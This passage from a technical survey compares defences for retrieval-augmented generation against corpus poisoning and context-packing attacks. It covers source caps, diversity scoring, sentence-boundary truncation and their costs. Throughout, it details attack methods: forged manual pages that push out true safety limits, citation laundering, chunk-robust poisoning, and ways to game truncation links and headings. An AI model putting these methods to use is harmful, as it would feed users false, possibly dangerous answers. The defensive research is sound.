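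Other defences limit how planted passages interact once they reach the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A planted passage can affect only the answer from its own group.

A simple vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose each of ten passages produces one answer, and the right answer leads by seven votes to three. Corrupting one passage can change the result to six to four, and corrupting two can force a tie. In general, the right answer is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of corrupted answers. RobustRAG's methods of combining answers are more elaborate, because models word the same answer in different ways. The guarantee requires a limit on corrupted passages, which a source cap can provide. With one passage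 per source, an attacker who controls two sources can corrupt at most two votes.

In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on six models, RobustRAG reduced the success of DenialRAG to between 3% and 42%. TrustRAG, the cluster filter with a second stage, left it at 24% to 73%. The highest rates under RobustRAG were on HotpotQA. Isolation handles HotpotQA's multi-document questions poorly even without an attack, because the model never reads the facts together. The InceptionRAG team tested a defence that answers from each document separately and takes a majority vote. It consistently reduced their attack's success, but it also markedly lowered accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions. The robot question would have the same problem, because its answer needs both E1 and E2.

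*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) isolates passages only to test them. The model answers from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another, favouring those ranked higher by the search, and puts that set into a single prompt. It therefore assumes that higher-ranked documents are more reliable. In the robot example, A1 and A2 agree with each other, contradict E1 and rank first. E2 doesn't state a limit, so it presumably contradicts neither side. The largest consistent set is then A1, A2 and E2, so the method would discard E1, the only passage with the true limit. Capping the forged source at one passage would leave one passage on each side, but A1 would still rank higher than E1.

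This filter is also vulnerable to attacks that combine several documents, because the documents that survive it go back into one prompt. The InceptionRAG attack still succeeded on 57% to 79% of questions against it, since neither of its two planted documents openly contradicts the evidence.

Sparse attention separates the documents inside the model. Normally, a language model's internal representation of each document can draw on the documents before it in the prompt. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) block those connections in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, but the model can still use every document when it writes the answer. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Llama-8B, including a comparison with RAGDefender, the filter that deletes groups of similar passages.

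| Planted documents | Normal attention | Sparse attention | RAGDefender | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 43% | 20% | 14% |

Sparse attention works best against a single planted document, which a cap must admit and a similarity filter can't compare with any others. It is much less effective against two or three. It offers no guarantee, because the model still processes the planted text while answering. The operator must also be able to change the model's attention, which isn't possible with models available only through a company's interface. Dekel and colleagues found that sparse attention reduced accuracy when there was no attack, though a short period of extra training restored it.

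### When the citation names the wrong source

Operators have to identify a bad source before they can block it or mark it down, and an answer's citations are the natural place to look. *CiteShade* describes an attack it calls citation laundering, which exploits this habit. An attacker who controls one source makes the model give a wrong answer and credit it to a different, trusted source that does not support it. The attack raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.01 to 0.68 while the correct evidence was still in the context, so measuring evidence survival would not have revealed it.

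The experiment measured the influence of sources by deleting them and recording how much the model's answer changed. In every case measured this way, the attacker's source had the most influence, and the cited source had almost none. A model's citations depend partly on position and on the markers already in the text, so a citation is weak evidence of what caused an answer. Vulnerability varied widely among the six models tested. One, which did not produce citations in the standard format, never laundered a citation, while the model most likely to cite did so in up to 84% of cases.

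Checking whether the cited source supports the answer could expose the mismatch, but it would not identify the document that caused it. Legitimate answers often fail such checks too. *CiteShade* cites earlier work in which only about 10% to 40% of citations in long answers were correct. The paper instead proposes deleting sources to find the responsible one, which takes a lot of computation. *RAGuard* (2026) uses a similar test that runs the model once for each passage plus one more time, so five passages require six runs. Removing one passage at a time can also miss planted documents that support each other, because the answer stays the same when only one of them is removed.

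Citation laundering makes it risky to adjust source weights automatically. If users report a wrong answer and the system lowers the weight of the source the answer cited, it penalizes the trusted source. A fixed cap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's citations.

### Costs on ordinary questions

No published experiment appears to have tested a per-source cap in a RAG system, with or without planted passages. The nearest evidence comes from web search. Fortune (2019) reported that Google announced its current limit of about two results per site in June 2019, after users complained about seeing many listings from the same site. Results became only slightly more diverse. Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz* (2019) covers a study of 10,000 search terms in which average site diversity rose from 90.23% to 90.72%. Anvil Media's *A Guide to Google's Site Diversity Change* reports a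 Searchmetrics analysis in which the share of searches with ten different domains in the top ten rose from 47.9% in March 2019 to 52.3% in June. Neither study measured whether people found better answers. The figures suggest that a cap of two rarely affects results from a collection as varied as the web, where most sites appear only once or twice even without a cap.

By contrast, the three machine manuals in the factory study by Hamilton and colleagues are a typical narrow collection, because most of what a worker needs to know about one machine is in one manual. With ten slots and a limit of two passages per document, a packer would take two passages from the right manual and up to four from the other two, then leave the remaining slots empty. If the limit applied per owner and all the manuals came from one manufacturer, the packer would take two passages in total.

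Google makes exceptions for the same reason. *Subdomains and subdirectories*, Cutts's post about the 2007 change, gives the example of a search for "ibm", where people probably want several results from ibm.com. However, an exception based on relevance weakens the bound. Attackers write their passages to be relevant, so a rule that lifts the cap for highly relevant sources may lift it for the attacker.

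A cap can even admit forged pages that the default rule would exclude. Suppose the ten highest-ranked passages all come from the official manual and two forged pages rank just below them. A cap of two passages per source removes eight of the manual's passages and admits the forged pages in their place. The attacker now holds at least two slots instead of none, which is still within the bound.

When all sources are honest, whether variety helps depends on the collection. Ross and colleagues measured a gain from documents of different genres of 24 points for their smallest model and 11 for their largest. Their 8-billion-parameter model still gained after they removed every document that stated the answer outright. But that test included no misleading documents, and a cap gives weak sources the same allowance as strong ones. Brouillette and colleagues lost accuracy by diversifying clean pools,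 but their result is only a rough guide to how much a cap would reduce accuracy, because the methods they tested penalise similarity regardless of source.

An operator can avoid much of the loss by exempting sources with verified ownership from the cap. The official manual could then fill as many slots as its ranking allows, while an attacker with m unverified sources would still get at most mc. Unlike Google's exception, this one depends on who controls a source, which an attacker cannot change by writing a more relevant page.

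## Cutting text at semantic boundaries

Even after diversity constraints and source caps determine which passages enter the context, the next passage may be longer than the space left. The default packer cuts it at the token limit, which can be mid-sentence or even mid-word. Semantic-boundary truncation moves the cut back to the end of the last complete unit of meaning, such as a sentence, paragraph or section. Palanisamy and colleagues list truncation boundaries among the weaknesses a packing attacker can exploit, but they do not explain how to choose boundaries for the remedy.

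An invented sentence from a genuine manual shows how a careless cut does harm:

> The robot may take up to 2,000 milliseconds to stop, according to an early draft of this manual, which the manufacturer withdrew as unsafe.

If the space runs out after the word "stop", the model receives a genuine passage that states the attacker's false limit. The manufacturer then seems to agree with the forged pages A1 and A2. A packer that cuts only at sentence ends would leave the whole sentence out.

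Truncation cuts text after the search, for one question, and the model never receives what it removes. Chunking splits documents when the system indexes them, but every piece stays in the collection, so a later search can still find the second half of a divided explanation. Compression deletes words throughout a passage and can break up the answer, as LLMLingua-2 often did in Bala's comparison.

### Finding the boundaries

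*Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of dividing text for indexing. A packer could cut text at the same boundaries.

| Boundary | How software finds it | Main difficulty for truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Punctuation, usually with a trained language tool | The next sentence may hold the exception |
| Paragraph | Blank lines and line breaks | Lengths vary widely |
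| Section | Headings and page layout | Many sections are too long to fit |
| Topic | A drop in similarity between neighbouring sentences | Someone has to choose a threshold |

Paragraph breaks can be unreliable places to cut text. Śmigielski and colleagues tested TextTiling, an older method that finds topic changes from shifts in vocabulary. When they moved each boundary to the nearest paragraph break, the method often returned the whole document undivided, so they used the nearest sentence end instead.

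Splitting by section keeps related text together but produces large units. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), splitting by document structure gave 911 passages, compared with 4,014 for fixed-size splitting. The smaller index was faster to search, at 431 milliseconds instead of 510. Large units are a drawback for truncation, however, because a packer that does not divide sections must often leave them out.

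Finding boundaries during indexing adds the least delay to a query, because the system can store the position of every sentence end in advance. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that instead compares the user's question with each sentence of a document. This lets the boundaries depend on what the user asked, but the comparison delays the answer.

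### A truncation procedure

A packer could truncate at sentence ends using the procedure below. Some existing systems use parts of it, but no published study appears to test all of it.

1. During indexing, record where each sentence, paragraph and section ends, and its length in tokens.
2. Link any sentences that would mislead if the packer separated them.
3. When a question arrives, add passages in the order set by the selection rule, as long as each one fits whole.
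4. When a passage does not fit, stop, skip it or try a smaller unit.
5. If trying a smaller unit, add linked groups of sentences from the start of the passage until the next group would exceed the budget.
6. Mark the place where text is missing, and count the mark towards the budget.

The choice in step 4 matters most. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes a packer that adds complete entries until the next one would exceed 5,000 tokens, then stops and leaves the remaining space empty. If the top entry alone is too long, the packer keeps its first 5,000 tokens without marking the cut. This exception prevents the failure described in *post-graph-rag*, where one oversized passage left the model with no document text. However, an attacker whose overlong document ranked first would get the entire budget.

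A packer that skips the passage can use the remaining space for a shorter one further down the ranking. The shorter passage may be less relevant, and an attacker can easily write one to fit.

Falling back to a smaller unit keeps part of the passage. Recursive chunkers already do this during indexing, splitting first at paragraphs, then at line breaks and finally at spaces. For questions that need precise answers, *MemFlow* (2026) keeps only the two most relevant sentences of each passage. It scores each sentence by its similarity to the question and the words they share. This is closer to a new selection rule than to truncation, because it can keep the end of a passage and drop the beginning.

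Step 2 is the hardest to get right. The sentence about the withdrawn draft is safe under a sentence rule only because its author used one sentence. If the manual instead said "This figure comes from an early draft" in a second sentence, the packer could cut between the claim and its source. Simple links would catch some of these cases:

- An exception that starts with "However", "Except" or "This does not apply" stays with the sentence before it.
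- A list under "Never do any of the following" keeps that line with every item, since each item alone reads as advice.
- A line such as "The contractor made these claims" stays with the claims.

If a linked group does not fit, the packer omits the whole group. Word lists like these would miss a qualification that is several paragraphs away or has no signal word. A language model could look for such links during indexing, but this would take more compute and introduce other errors. Units smaller than a sentence make the problem worse. *From Context to EDUs* describes selecting elementary discourse units, which are often single clauses, so such a packer could select a claim and omit its exception.

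### The limits of a clean cut

In the robot example, A1 and A2 take 850 tokens and leave 150 for E1. Suppose E1 has five 40-token sentences, and the true limit of 200 milliseconds appears in the last one.

| Rule | Tokens of E1 kept | Text the model receives from E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the token limit | 150 | Three sentences and three-quarters of the fourth |
| Cut at a sentence end | 120 | Three sentences |
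| Whole passages only | 0 | None |

All three rules lose the answer. The token cut keeps 39% of the evidence tokens, the sentence cut keeps 32%, and the whole-passage rule keeps none. Even if the packer skips E1, E2 does not fit because its 180 tokens exceed the space left.

If the answer were in one of the first three sentences, the token cut and the sentence cut would both keep it. The two rules differ only on the fourth sentence, where the token cut keeps a fragment that may be useful or misleading. The sentence cut helps by removing broken statements, but it cannot reverse displacement because it never keeps any part of E1 that a token cut would lose.

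Larger units can even make an attack cheaper. If the budget is B tokens and the first unit of the next passage is u tokens long, forged text ranked above that passage can exclude all of it by taking

B − u + 1

tokens. With a budget of 1,000, that is 1,000 tokens for a token cut, 961 for a sentence cut and 801 for a rule that keeps E1 whole or not at all. The attacker also needs slightly less text to remove just the answer. Under the sentence rule, 801 tokens of forged text remove E1's last sentence, while a token cut removes it completely only once the forged text reaches 840.

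*MemFlow*'s sentence selection could keep the answer in the context here. Taking the two most relevant sentences from each of the four passages would use 320 tokens if every sentence had 40, and E1's last sentence would probably be one of the two chosen from E1. But the forged pages would still supply half the text, and the model would read each sentence without the text around it.

### What chunking tests show about accuracy and cost

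No published study appears to compare ways of cutting the last passage while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence from non-adversarial settings comes from work on chunking, where researchers have debated for years whether semantic boundaries are worth the extra computation.

Qu, Bao and Tu (2024), in *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, compared fixed-size passages with two methods that group sentences by meaning. They joined short texts from Natural Questions into longer documents with abrupt changes of subject. Starting a new passage at each topic change in these documents raised the F1 score for finding the right documents from 43.8% to 63.9%. Fixed-size passages did best on all four question sets whose documents they had not joined. When GPT-4o-mini wrote answers from the retrieved passages, average answer quality differed between methods by no more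 than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is usually the maximum. The study is evidence against spending extra computation on topic boundaries. It does not show whether sentence boundaries matter, because even the fixed-size method counted sentences rather than tokens, so none of the three methods broke a sentence.

Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, came closer to testing packing. They filled budgets of 500 to 10,000 tokens with passages in ranked order and had an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model answer questions from them. The model answered better from passages made of whole sentences than from fixed token windows. Grouping sentences by topic did not improve the answers further at budgets up to about 5,000 tokens, and improved them only slightly at larger ones. Overlap between neighbouring passages, a common protection against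 split sentences, did not measurably improve the answers, and an overlap of 20% created 25% more passages to index.

The advantage of whole sentences in that test may come partly from better search results, since the method changed what the system indexed as well as what the model read. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between plain token windows and 512-token windows adjusted to end at sentence boundaries. The comparison measured recall in the top 100 results for three embedding models on two collections, each at two sizes. Sentence windows had higher recall in seven of the twelve cases and plain token windows in five, and the gap never exceeded 1.5 points. Topic-based passages had lower recall than both in all twelve.

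Passage length may explain part of the disagreement. Bennani and Moslonka used passages as short as 50 tokens, in which one broken sentence can be half the text, while a 512-token window contains many whole sentences. Caspari and colleagues also gave credit for any passage from the right document, even if its boundary had cut off the answer, so their measure could miss the harm that a truncation rule should prevent.

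Śmigielski and colleagues compared the accuracy and computing time of text-splitting methods on eleven document sets. With recursive splitting by meaning, a passage overlapping the answer appeared in the top five results 89.4% of the time, averaged over the sets, compared with 87.7% for fixed-size splitting. Fixed-size splitting took less than a second per set, while the recursive method took almost 12 minutes on a set of novels merged into one document. LumberChunker, which uses a language model to find the boundaries, took nearly ten hours on one set of Polish questions and exceeded the 48-hour limit on seven of the eleven sets. Each method ran on about a quarter of a server with four Nvidia H100 processors.

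Fixed-size splitting loses some of its efficiency advantage when documents change. An added sentence shifts every later window, so the system must embed those windows again. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) measured this on pairs of successive Wikipedia revisions in Chinese and English. The system had to re-embed 57–68% of the new text with fixed-size splitting and 38–56% with a method that splits at paragraphs first. With a retrieval budget of 2,048 tokens, the methods' recall differed by less than two points in either language.

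Papers on some newer methods report better results. *Document Segmentation Matters for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) groups sentences by their similarity to a summary of the document and reports significant gains in retrieval and exact-match answers. *Breaking It Down* (2025) reports higher quality and lower computing cost than existing chunking methods. Cutting at topic boundaries may be worthwhile in some collections, but the broader comparisons give no reason to expect this by default.

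Truncating at sentence ends avoids most of this overhead, because the packer only looks up positions stored during indexing. It leaves some of the budget unused, though. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a unit, the average loss is about half a unit, or 20 tokens for E1's sentences. With 200-token paragraphs, it would be about 100 tokens, a tenth of the robot budget.

### Attacks on systems that split documents

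Three studies of corpus poisoning examine what happens when the system splits the planted documents. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) first ran three older attacks, including PoisonedRAG, on a system that searched whole documents. The attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the question set and the answering model. When the researchers added chunking and a reranker, the success rate fell to between 12% and 37%.

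These figures do not show how much of the fall came from chunking, because they added both steps together. A separate measurement suggests that chunking had some effect. For each planted document, they took the piece most similar to the question and divided its similarity score by the whole document's score. For the older attacks, the median ratio fell from about 0.7 with 512-character pieces to about 0.3 with 128-character pieces. Splitting had separated the parts of the text that made the document a good match.

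Nie and colleagues then built an attack that allows for unknown boundaries and reranking. It succeeded about 88–94% of the time with 512-character pieces and 80–86% with 128-character pieces. With late chunking, in which the embedding model processes the whole document before the system divides it, the success rate at 128 characters was 70–77%. Small pieces therefore weakened even the adapted attack, though not enough to protect users. It is unclear how much allowing for unknown boundaries helps the attack. Nie and colleagues write that removing this feature lowered success by 11 points, but their table shows a fall from 92% to 61% with GPT-4o.

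*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to write planted texts that still work when a passage boundary splits them. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with 128-token passages and Llama3-8B answering, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best older attack. Some older attacks improved with larger passages, which were less likely to split the planted text. Confundo weakened slightly as passages grew, because more surrounding text diluted its short message, but it had the highest success rate at every size tested.

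Reranking made less difference in these tests than Nie and colleagues' results might suggest. It lowered Confundo's success rate to 78% and left AuthChain at 55%. The two studies used different attacks and question sets, but the contrast is a reason to test chunking and reranking separately.

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, found that chunking gave no protection against their attack, which plants 40 or 60 documents in a collection of up to two million to promote a product or treatment, such as payday loans for people in debt, across a whole topic. Splitting documents into 512-token passages that overlapped by 128 tokens, instead of keeping them whole, raised the attack's success rate by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points. With 40 planted documents among two million, for example, the rate rose from 29.49% to 29.74%.

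Passage size probably explains much of the difference between these results. At four characters per token, the smallest pieces in the study by Nie and colleagues held about 32 tokens, less than one of E1's sentences. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, roughly enough to fill a 128-token passage, so a boundary was likely to divide them, while Confundo's averaged 31 words. Nearly all the planted documents in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* had an estimated 580 to 650 tokens, slightly too long for one 512-token passage, so each was split into only a few passages. The overlap probably kept the promoted claim with its supporting evidence. Passages of 512 tokens are also closer to common practice. Chen, Wang and Zhang list default or recommended sizes of 500 to 1,024 tokens for products from Google, Microsoft and LlamaIndex.

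None of these experiments tests truncation during packing. Chunking happens before the search, so each piece of a planted document must rank high enough on its own, whereas a packer cuts a passage that has already ranked high enough. The packer also tends to cut different text. Chunking splits all documents, including the attacker's, but the packer usually cuts the last passage it admits. In a successful packing attack, the forged passages rank first and the packer cuts the evidence. A finding that splitting weakens planted text therefore cannot show that truncation would protect E1.

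The three studies also varied passage size or compared split with unsplit documents. None compared cutting at sentence ends with cutting at arbitrary points for the same passage size, and none reported whether the evidence survived. No published study appears to test semantic-boundary truncation as a defence against a packing attack.

### How an attacker might exploit the boundaries

The rule depends on punctuation, headings and wording, all of which the attacker controls in a planted document. The weaknesses below follow from how the rule works, but no experiment has tested them.

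A planted passage could contain one sentence hundreds of tokens long. If the packer never splits sentences and lets a top-ranked one exceed its normal allowance, that sentence could take up most of the context. A maximum length for any unit would prevent this. The packer could drop longer units or cut them at that limit. Dropping them is safer against an attacker but would also remove genuine tables, legal clauses and code, which often run for a long time without a sentence ending.

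An attacker can similarly exploit the links that keep exceptions with their claims. If "However" always joins a sentence to the one before it, a planted passage that uses the word throughout becomes a single unit, which the packer must keep or drop whole. The maximum length should therefore apply to linked groups as well as to single sentences. This limit would occasionally separate a real exception from its claim, and if the packer omits the exception, it should omit the claim too.

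Headings are riskier because a packer may use them as a guide to what the text contains. If the packer repeats the section heading above every excerpt to give the model context, an attacker could write the false limit into the heading and have it repeated each time. A heading such as "Safety exceptions" could also gain priority for a forged paragraph if the packer preserves exceptions first. An operator can reduce both risks by counting headings towards the budget, printing each one once and giving no passage extra priority because of its heading.

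Attackers can also exploit the space that the rule leaves empty. If forged passages take 965 of the 1,000 tokens, a token cut still admits 35 tokens of E1, but a sentence cut admits none because E1's first sentence needs 40. To do this deliberately, an attacker would need a good estimate of the budget and of which passages will rank highest. The attacker gains little from cuts at sentence ends, since a 35-token fragment rarely adds much, but gains more when text is cut only between paragraphs or sections. Sentence ends, with links for exceptions and a maximum length, are therefore a safer default than larger units.

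## Combining the three defences and counting their cost

A single packer can apply all three defences. The version below uses the MMR score and divides it by length, as in Bala. No published study appears to test this combination.

```
inputs: question, token budget B, cap t per source, pool size n,
        relevance floor, maximum unit length
        (B excludes space reserved for source labels and gap marks)

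pool = the n best passages from the search, after reranking

for each passage in pool:
    look up its recorded source
    split it into sentences, keeping linked sentences together
    for each resulting unit:
        skip it if it is too long or below the relevance floor
        otherwise store it with its source, length and position

context = empty
repeat:
    allowed = stored units not in context that fit into both
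              the space left in B and the space left in t for their source
    if allowed is empty, stop
    for each unit in allowed:
        gain = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest unit in context
    if no gain is above zero, stop
    add the unit with the highest gain ÷ length

return the units to document order, mark the gaps, and pass them to the model
```

### Why the order of the steps matters

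The packer has to apply the cap while it selects. If it filled the budget by rank and then trimmed each source to 250 tokens, A1 and A2 would take 850 tokens and three sentences of E1 would take 120. Trimming the forged pages would free 350 tokens, but selection would already be over, so E2 would still be missing.

Splitting must also come before selection. A1 is 450 tokens long, so a packer that selected whole passages under a 250-token cap would have to reject it, along with any genuine passage of that length. The source lookup comes before splitting, so that every sentence inherits its passage's label.

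Removing near-duplicates from the pool at the start would leave fewer units to score, but it would also let the attacker delete evidence. If a forged page copied E1 and changed only the limit, a filter that keeps the higher-ranked of two near-duplicates could discard E1 before the cap took effect. In the packer above, the resemblance only lowers E1's score, so E1 can still be included if there is room.

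### The example with all three defences

We assume that the attacker controls two sources, one for each forged page, and that E1 and E2 each have their own source. The budget is 1,000 tokens and the cap is 250. Forged sentences are 50 tokens long, E1's are 40 and E2's are 45. Every sentence has the relevance of its passage, and λ is 0.7. The figures exclude source labels and gap marks.

| Rule | A1 | A2 | E1 | E2 | Forged share | Tokens unused |
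|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 450 | 400 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Fill the budget, then apply the cap | 250 | 250 | 120 | 0 | 81% | 380 |
| Combined packer | 250 | 250 | 200 | 180 | 57% | 120 |

The combined packer has an evidence survival rate of 100%, but it also keeps five sentences from each forged page, and the attacker's text still takes up 500 of the 880 tokens. The context contains the false limit from two apparent sources and the true limit from one.

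The token cap alone gives the same forged share and keeps the same evidence. Diversity affects only which forged sentences get in, and the sentence rule only ensures that the forged pages end with a complete sentence.

The scores matter once the attacker adds a third source, because the cap alone no longer protects the evidence. A forged sentence with a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 to one already chosen scores 0.345 ÷ 50, or 0.0069 per token. A sentence from E2 with a similarity of 0.60 to E1 scores 0.415 ÷ 45, or 0.0092, so the packer picks it first. If the attacker rewords the forged sentences until their similarity is 0.50, they score 0.0096 and rank above E2. The packer then admits all of E1, 750 forged tokens and only one sentence of E2. Shorter forged sentences would score even higher per token.

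### Where the rules conflict

A source cap can force the system to include weak passages once a good manual has reached its limit. A relevance floor reduces this problem. *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (Cheng and Lai, 2026) describes a laptop system that drops passages with a reranker score below 0.45 and also cuts the list where scores fall sharply. A floor has little effect on forged passages written to score highly.

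The cap, the floor and the whole-sentence rule can all leave space empty. In the example, leaving 120 tokens unused loses no genuine evidence, because only forged text remains in the pool. If A1 and A2 were long genuine manuals, the same gap would waste space. A second pass could ignore the cap and fill the gap after every other unit has been considered. Here it would not displace any evidence, but it would add two forged sentences and raise the attacker's share to 61%. Answers can still be good when some space is empty. Bala's submodular packer, for example, used less of its budget than the default rule and still produced more accurate answers.

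The conflict between diversity and corroboration is harder to resolve. Suppose an independent manual, E3, confirms the 200-millisecond limit in almost the same words as E1. If its sentences are 40 tokens long, with a relevance of 0.86 and a similarity of 0.95, they score 0.0079 per token. The packer would select the reworded forged sentences first, because they score 0.0096. It could waive the similarity penalty between sources whose separate ownership the operator has verified, but waiving it for unverified sources would let an attacker fake agreement.

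In *Less can be More*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) compared ways of ordering candidate passages for questions that need several documents. Two diversity methods, MMR and Dartboard, often placed less of the evidence at the top than ordinary dense ranking did. Cai and Zafarani attribute this to the similarity between supporting documents.

### Replacing passages within a fixed budget

One way to ease this conflict is to score agreement and repetition separately. Lahmy and Yozevitch (2025), in *Replace, Don't Expand*, do this in SEAL-RAG, a system that swaps passages in and out of a context with a fixed number of slots. It scores each candidate passage as

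λ₁ · gap + λ₂ · corroboration + λ₃ · novelty − λ₄ · redundancy

The gap term rewards a passage that supplies a missing fact, corroboration rewards support for an uncertain one, and novelty rewards mentions of new people, things or relationships. Redundancy measures how much wording a passage shares with those already in the context.

SEAL-RAG starts with an ordinary search. A language model lists the facts in the retrieved passages, judges whether they are enough to answer the question, and identifies what is missing. For example, if the passages mention a film's director but not the director's birth date, the system searches for that date. It then replaces the lowest-scoring passage with the best new one if the new one scores higher by a set margin. A new passage cannot be removed in the next round, which prevents the system from swapping the same passages back and forth.

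On 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with five slots and GPT-4o, SEAL-RAG answered 74% correctly and ordinary retrieval answered 62%. Of SEAL-RAG's passages, 96% came from the needed pages, compared with 34% for ordinary retrieval. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with three slots, SEAL-RAG answered 77% correctly and ordinary retrieval answered 68%.

Some of the reported figures do not fit a fixed number of slots. Each HotpotQA question has two supporting pages and each passage is one page, so one slot can hold at most half of the evidence, yet the reported recall for one slot with GPT-4o is 62%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, ordinary retrieval's results imply about 2.3 needed pages per question, so five full slots could not be 96% needed pages. SEAL-RAG's final set must have averaged about two pages, not five. The results show that the whole procedure improved answers, but they do not isolate the effect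 of replacing passages while the context size stays constant.

The fixed limit also doesn't cap the total computation. The model writes the answer only once, but every round adds a search and more model calls to extract and check facts. Lahmy and Yozevitch report no latencies or token counts, but they show that most of the benefit comes early. With one slot on HotpotQA, average accuracy across four models rose from 29% without a repair round to 64% with one round and 70% with up to five.

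The experiments included no attacker. Two forged pages that agree could receive the corroboration reward, and each new search gives planted documents another chance to enter the context. This scoring could serve as a defence only if source labels limited which passages count as corroboration.

### The cost of a larger pool

Finding more passages takes little time on a server. *RAGMark* (2026), a set of RAG performance tests run on data-centre graphics processors, measured less than 35 milliseconds for embedding the question and retrieving ten passages. Generating the answer took most of the time.

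Reranking takes longer. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that reranking 50 candidates took slightly over a second with a mid-sized model and more than 2.5 seconds with a large one.

Under heavy traffic, requests also wait for the reranker. Cai and Zafarani simulated this with a 3-billion-parameter answering model and separate GPUs for reranking and answering. With 50 candidates per question, most of the delay came from the queue for the answering model. With 100 candidates, most of it came from the reranker's queue once questions arrived at a rate of one per second.

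Their system, PACE, adjusts the number of reranked candidates to the load. It estimates how long each queue will take to clear. If the reranker's queue is no longer than the answering model's, PACE reranks 100 candidates. Otherwise it multiplies the difference in waiting time by the reranker's speed to get the excess workload E, measured in passages, and sets the number of candidates to

D = max(20, 100 − 8 × ⌊E / 8⌋)

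The brackets mean rounding down, and 8 is the number of passages the reranker processes at once. If the reranker handles 60 passages per second and its queue is 0.75 seconds longer, E is 45 and D falls to 60. The answering model still receives five passages, so the reranking budget adapts without changing the context budget.

PACE first moves candidates that cover new parts of the question towards the top, to avoid losing evidence when D falls. On HotpotQA, all the needed evidence reached the final five passages for 41.1% of questions when the reranker received 100 candidates in their original order. With PACE, the figure was 62.4% with 50 candidates and 60.3% with 20. These tests excluded questions whose evidence was not all in the top 100. The improvement was already 19.7 points with 80 candidates, and dropping 20 candidates could hardly account for that alone. PACE can also reorder passages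 after reranking, which probably explains much of the gain.

These experiments did not include an attacker either, and the method could help one in two ways. PACE raises the scores of passages that resemble the most relevant candidates, which could help A2 if A1 ranks first. An attacker could also send many questions to lengthen the queue, so that the system reranks only 20 candidates and drops evidence further down. An operator who uses adaptive budgeting as part of a defence should set the minimum budget by testing whether evidence survives, as well as how fast the system runs.

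### The cost of selection

For n candidate units and k selections, the diversity penalty requires about n × k similarity comparisons. In the example, selecting 19 sentences from 50 passages of five sentences each takes about 250 × 19 = 4,750 comparisons. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, that is roughly 5 million multiplications, while a 4-billion-parameter model performs about 4 billion to process one token.

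This estimate assumes that the packer stores each unit's highest similarity so far and compares the unit only with the latest addition. Repeating every comparison in each round would take about nine times as many comparisons. Peng and colleagues also need the average similarity of all candidate pairs to set their penalty, which takes 31,125 comparisons for 250 units. To reduce this number, they suggest using fewer candidates or sampling pairs at random. They describe the added work as lightweight but give no timings.

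Selection time depends heavily on what the software selects. In Cai and Zafarani's tests, choosing among at most 100 passages took less than 0.007% of the 95th-percentile latency, a share that looks especially small because the latency includes time spent waiting in queues. *Query-Aware Token Budgeting for Efficient Late-Interaction Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) reports much slower selection in a search over document images, which selects among many vectors per document. Greedy selection that recalculated every gain took 538 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds for taking the highest-scoring vectors. The greedy method also ranked documents better, scoring 0.665 against 0.632 on a measure with a maximum of 1.

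Creating the sentence vectors can take far longer than the comparisons if the system does it only when a question arrives. On Cheng and Lai's laptop, the embedding model processed 3,325 tokens per second on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for such models, and 367 on the main processor. Embedding the sentences of 50 passages with 200 tokens each would take 3 seconds on the NPU or 27 seconds on the main processor. Computing the vectors during indexing avoids this delay but requires more storage. If each passage has five sentences, the system must store about five times as many vectors.

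### Small devices

On a phone or laptop, reading the context is often the slowest step. Cheng and Lai ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop and tested it with 120 Wikipedia questions. The times below for 880 and 1,000 tokens are calculated from the reading speeds they measured.

| Processor | Tokens read per second | Time for 880 tokens | Time for 1,000 tokens | Measured energy per question |
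|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | 787 | 1.1 s | 1.3 s | 315 J |
| Main processor | 43 | 20 s | 23 s | 1,251 J |
| Integrated graphics | 25 | 35 s | 40 s | 2,051 J |

Leaving 120 tokens unused, as the combined packer does, would save almost 3 seconds on the main processor but only 0.15 seconds on the NPU. Retrieval took 3.1 of the 9.5 seconds per question on the NPU, so a larger pool could add more time there than a somewhat longer context. An extra round of SEAL-RAG would be slow on the main processor, because reading another 1,000 tokens would add about 23 seconds before the model started writing.

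Other devices show similar delays. *Pocket RAG* (2026), a first-aid assistant on a 2023 flagship phone, initially took more than 14 seconds to process its prompt. Optimisation reduced the wait for the first word to 3.7 seconds. *SmartRAG* (2026) reports a median wait of 36.9 seconds in one phone configuration, mostly for processing retrieved text. In *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (2026), answering a question from start to finish took about 20 seconds on a Jetson, a small computer with a graphics processor, and from one to more than two minutes on devices without a graphics processor.

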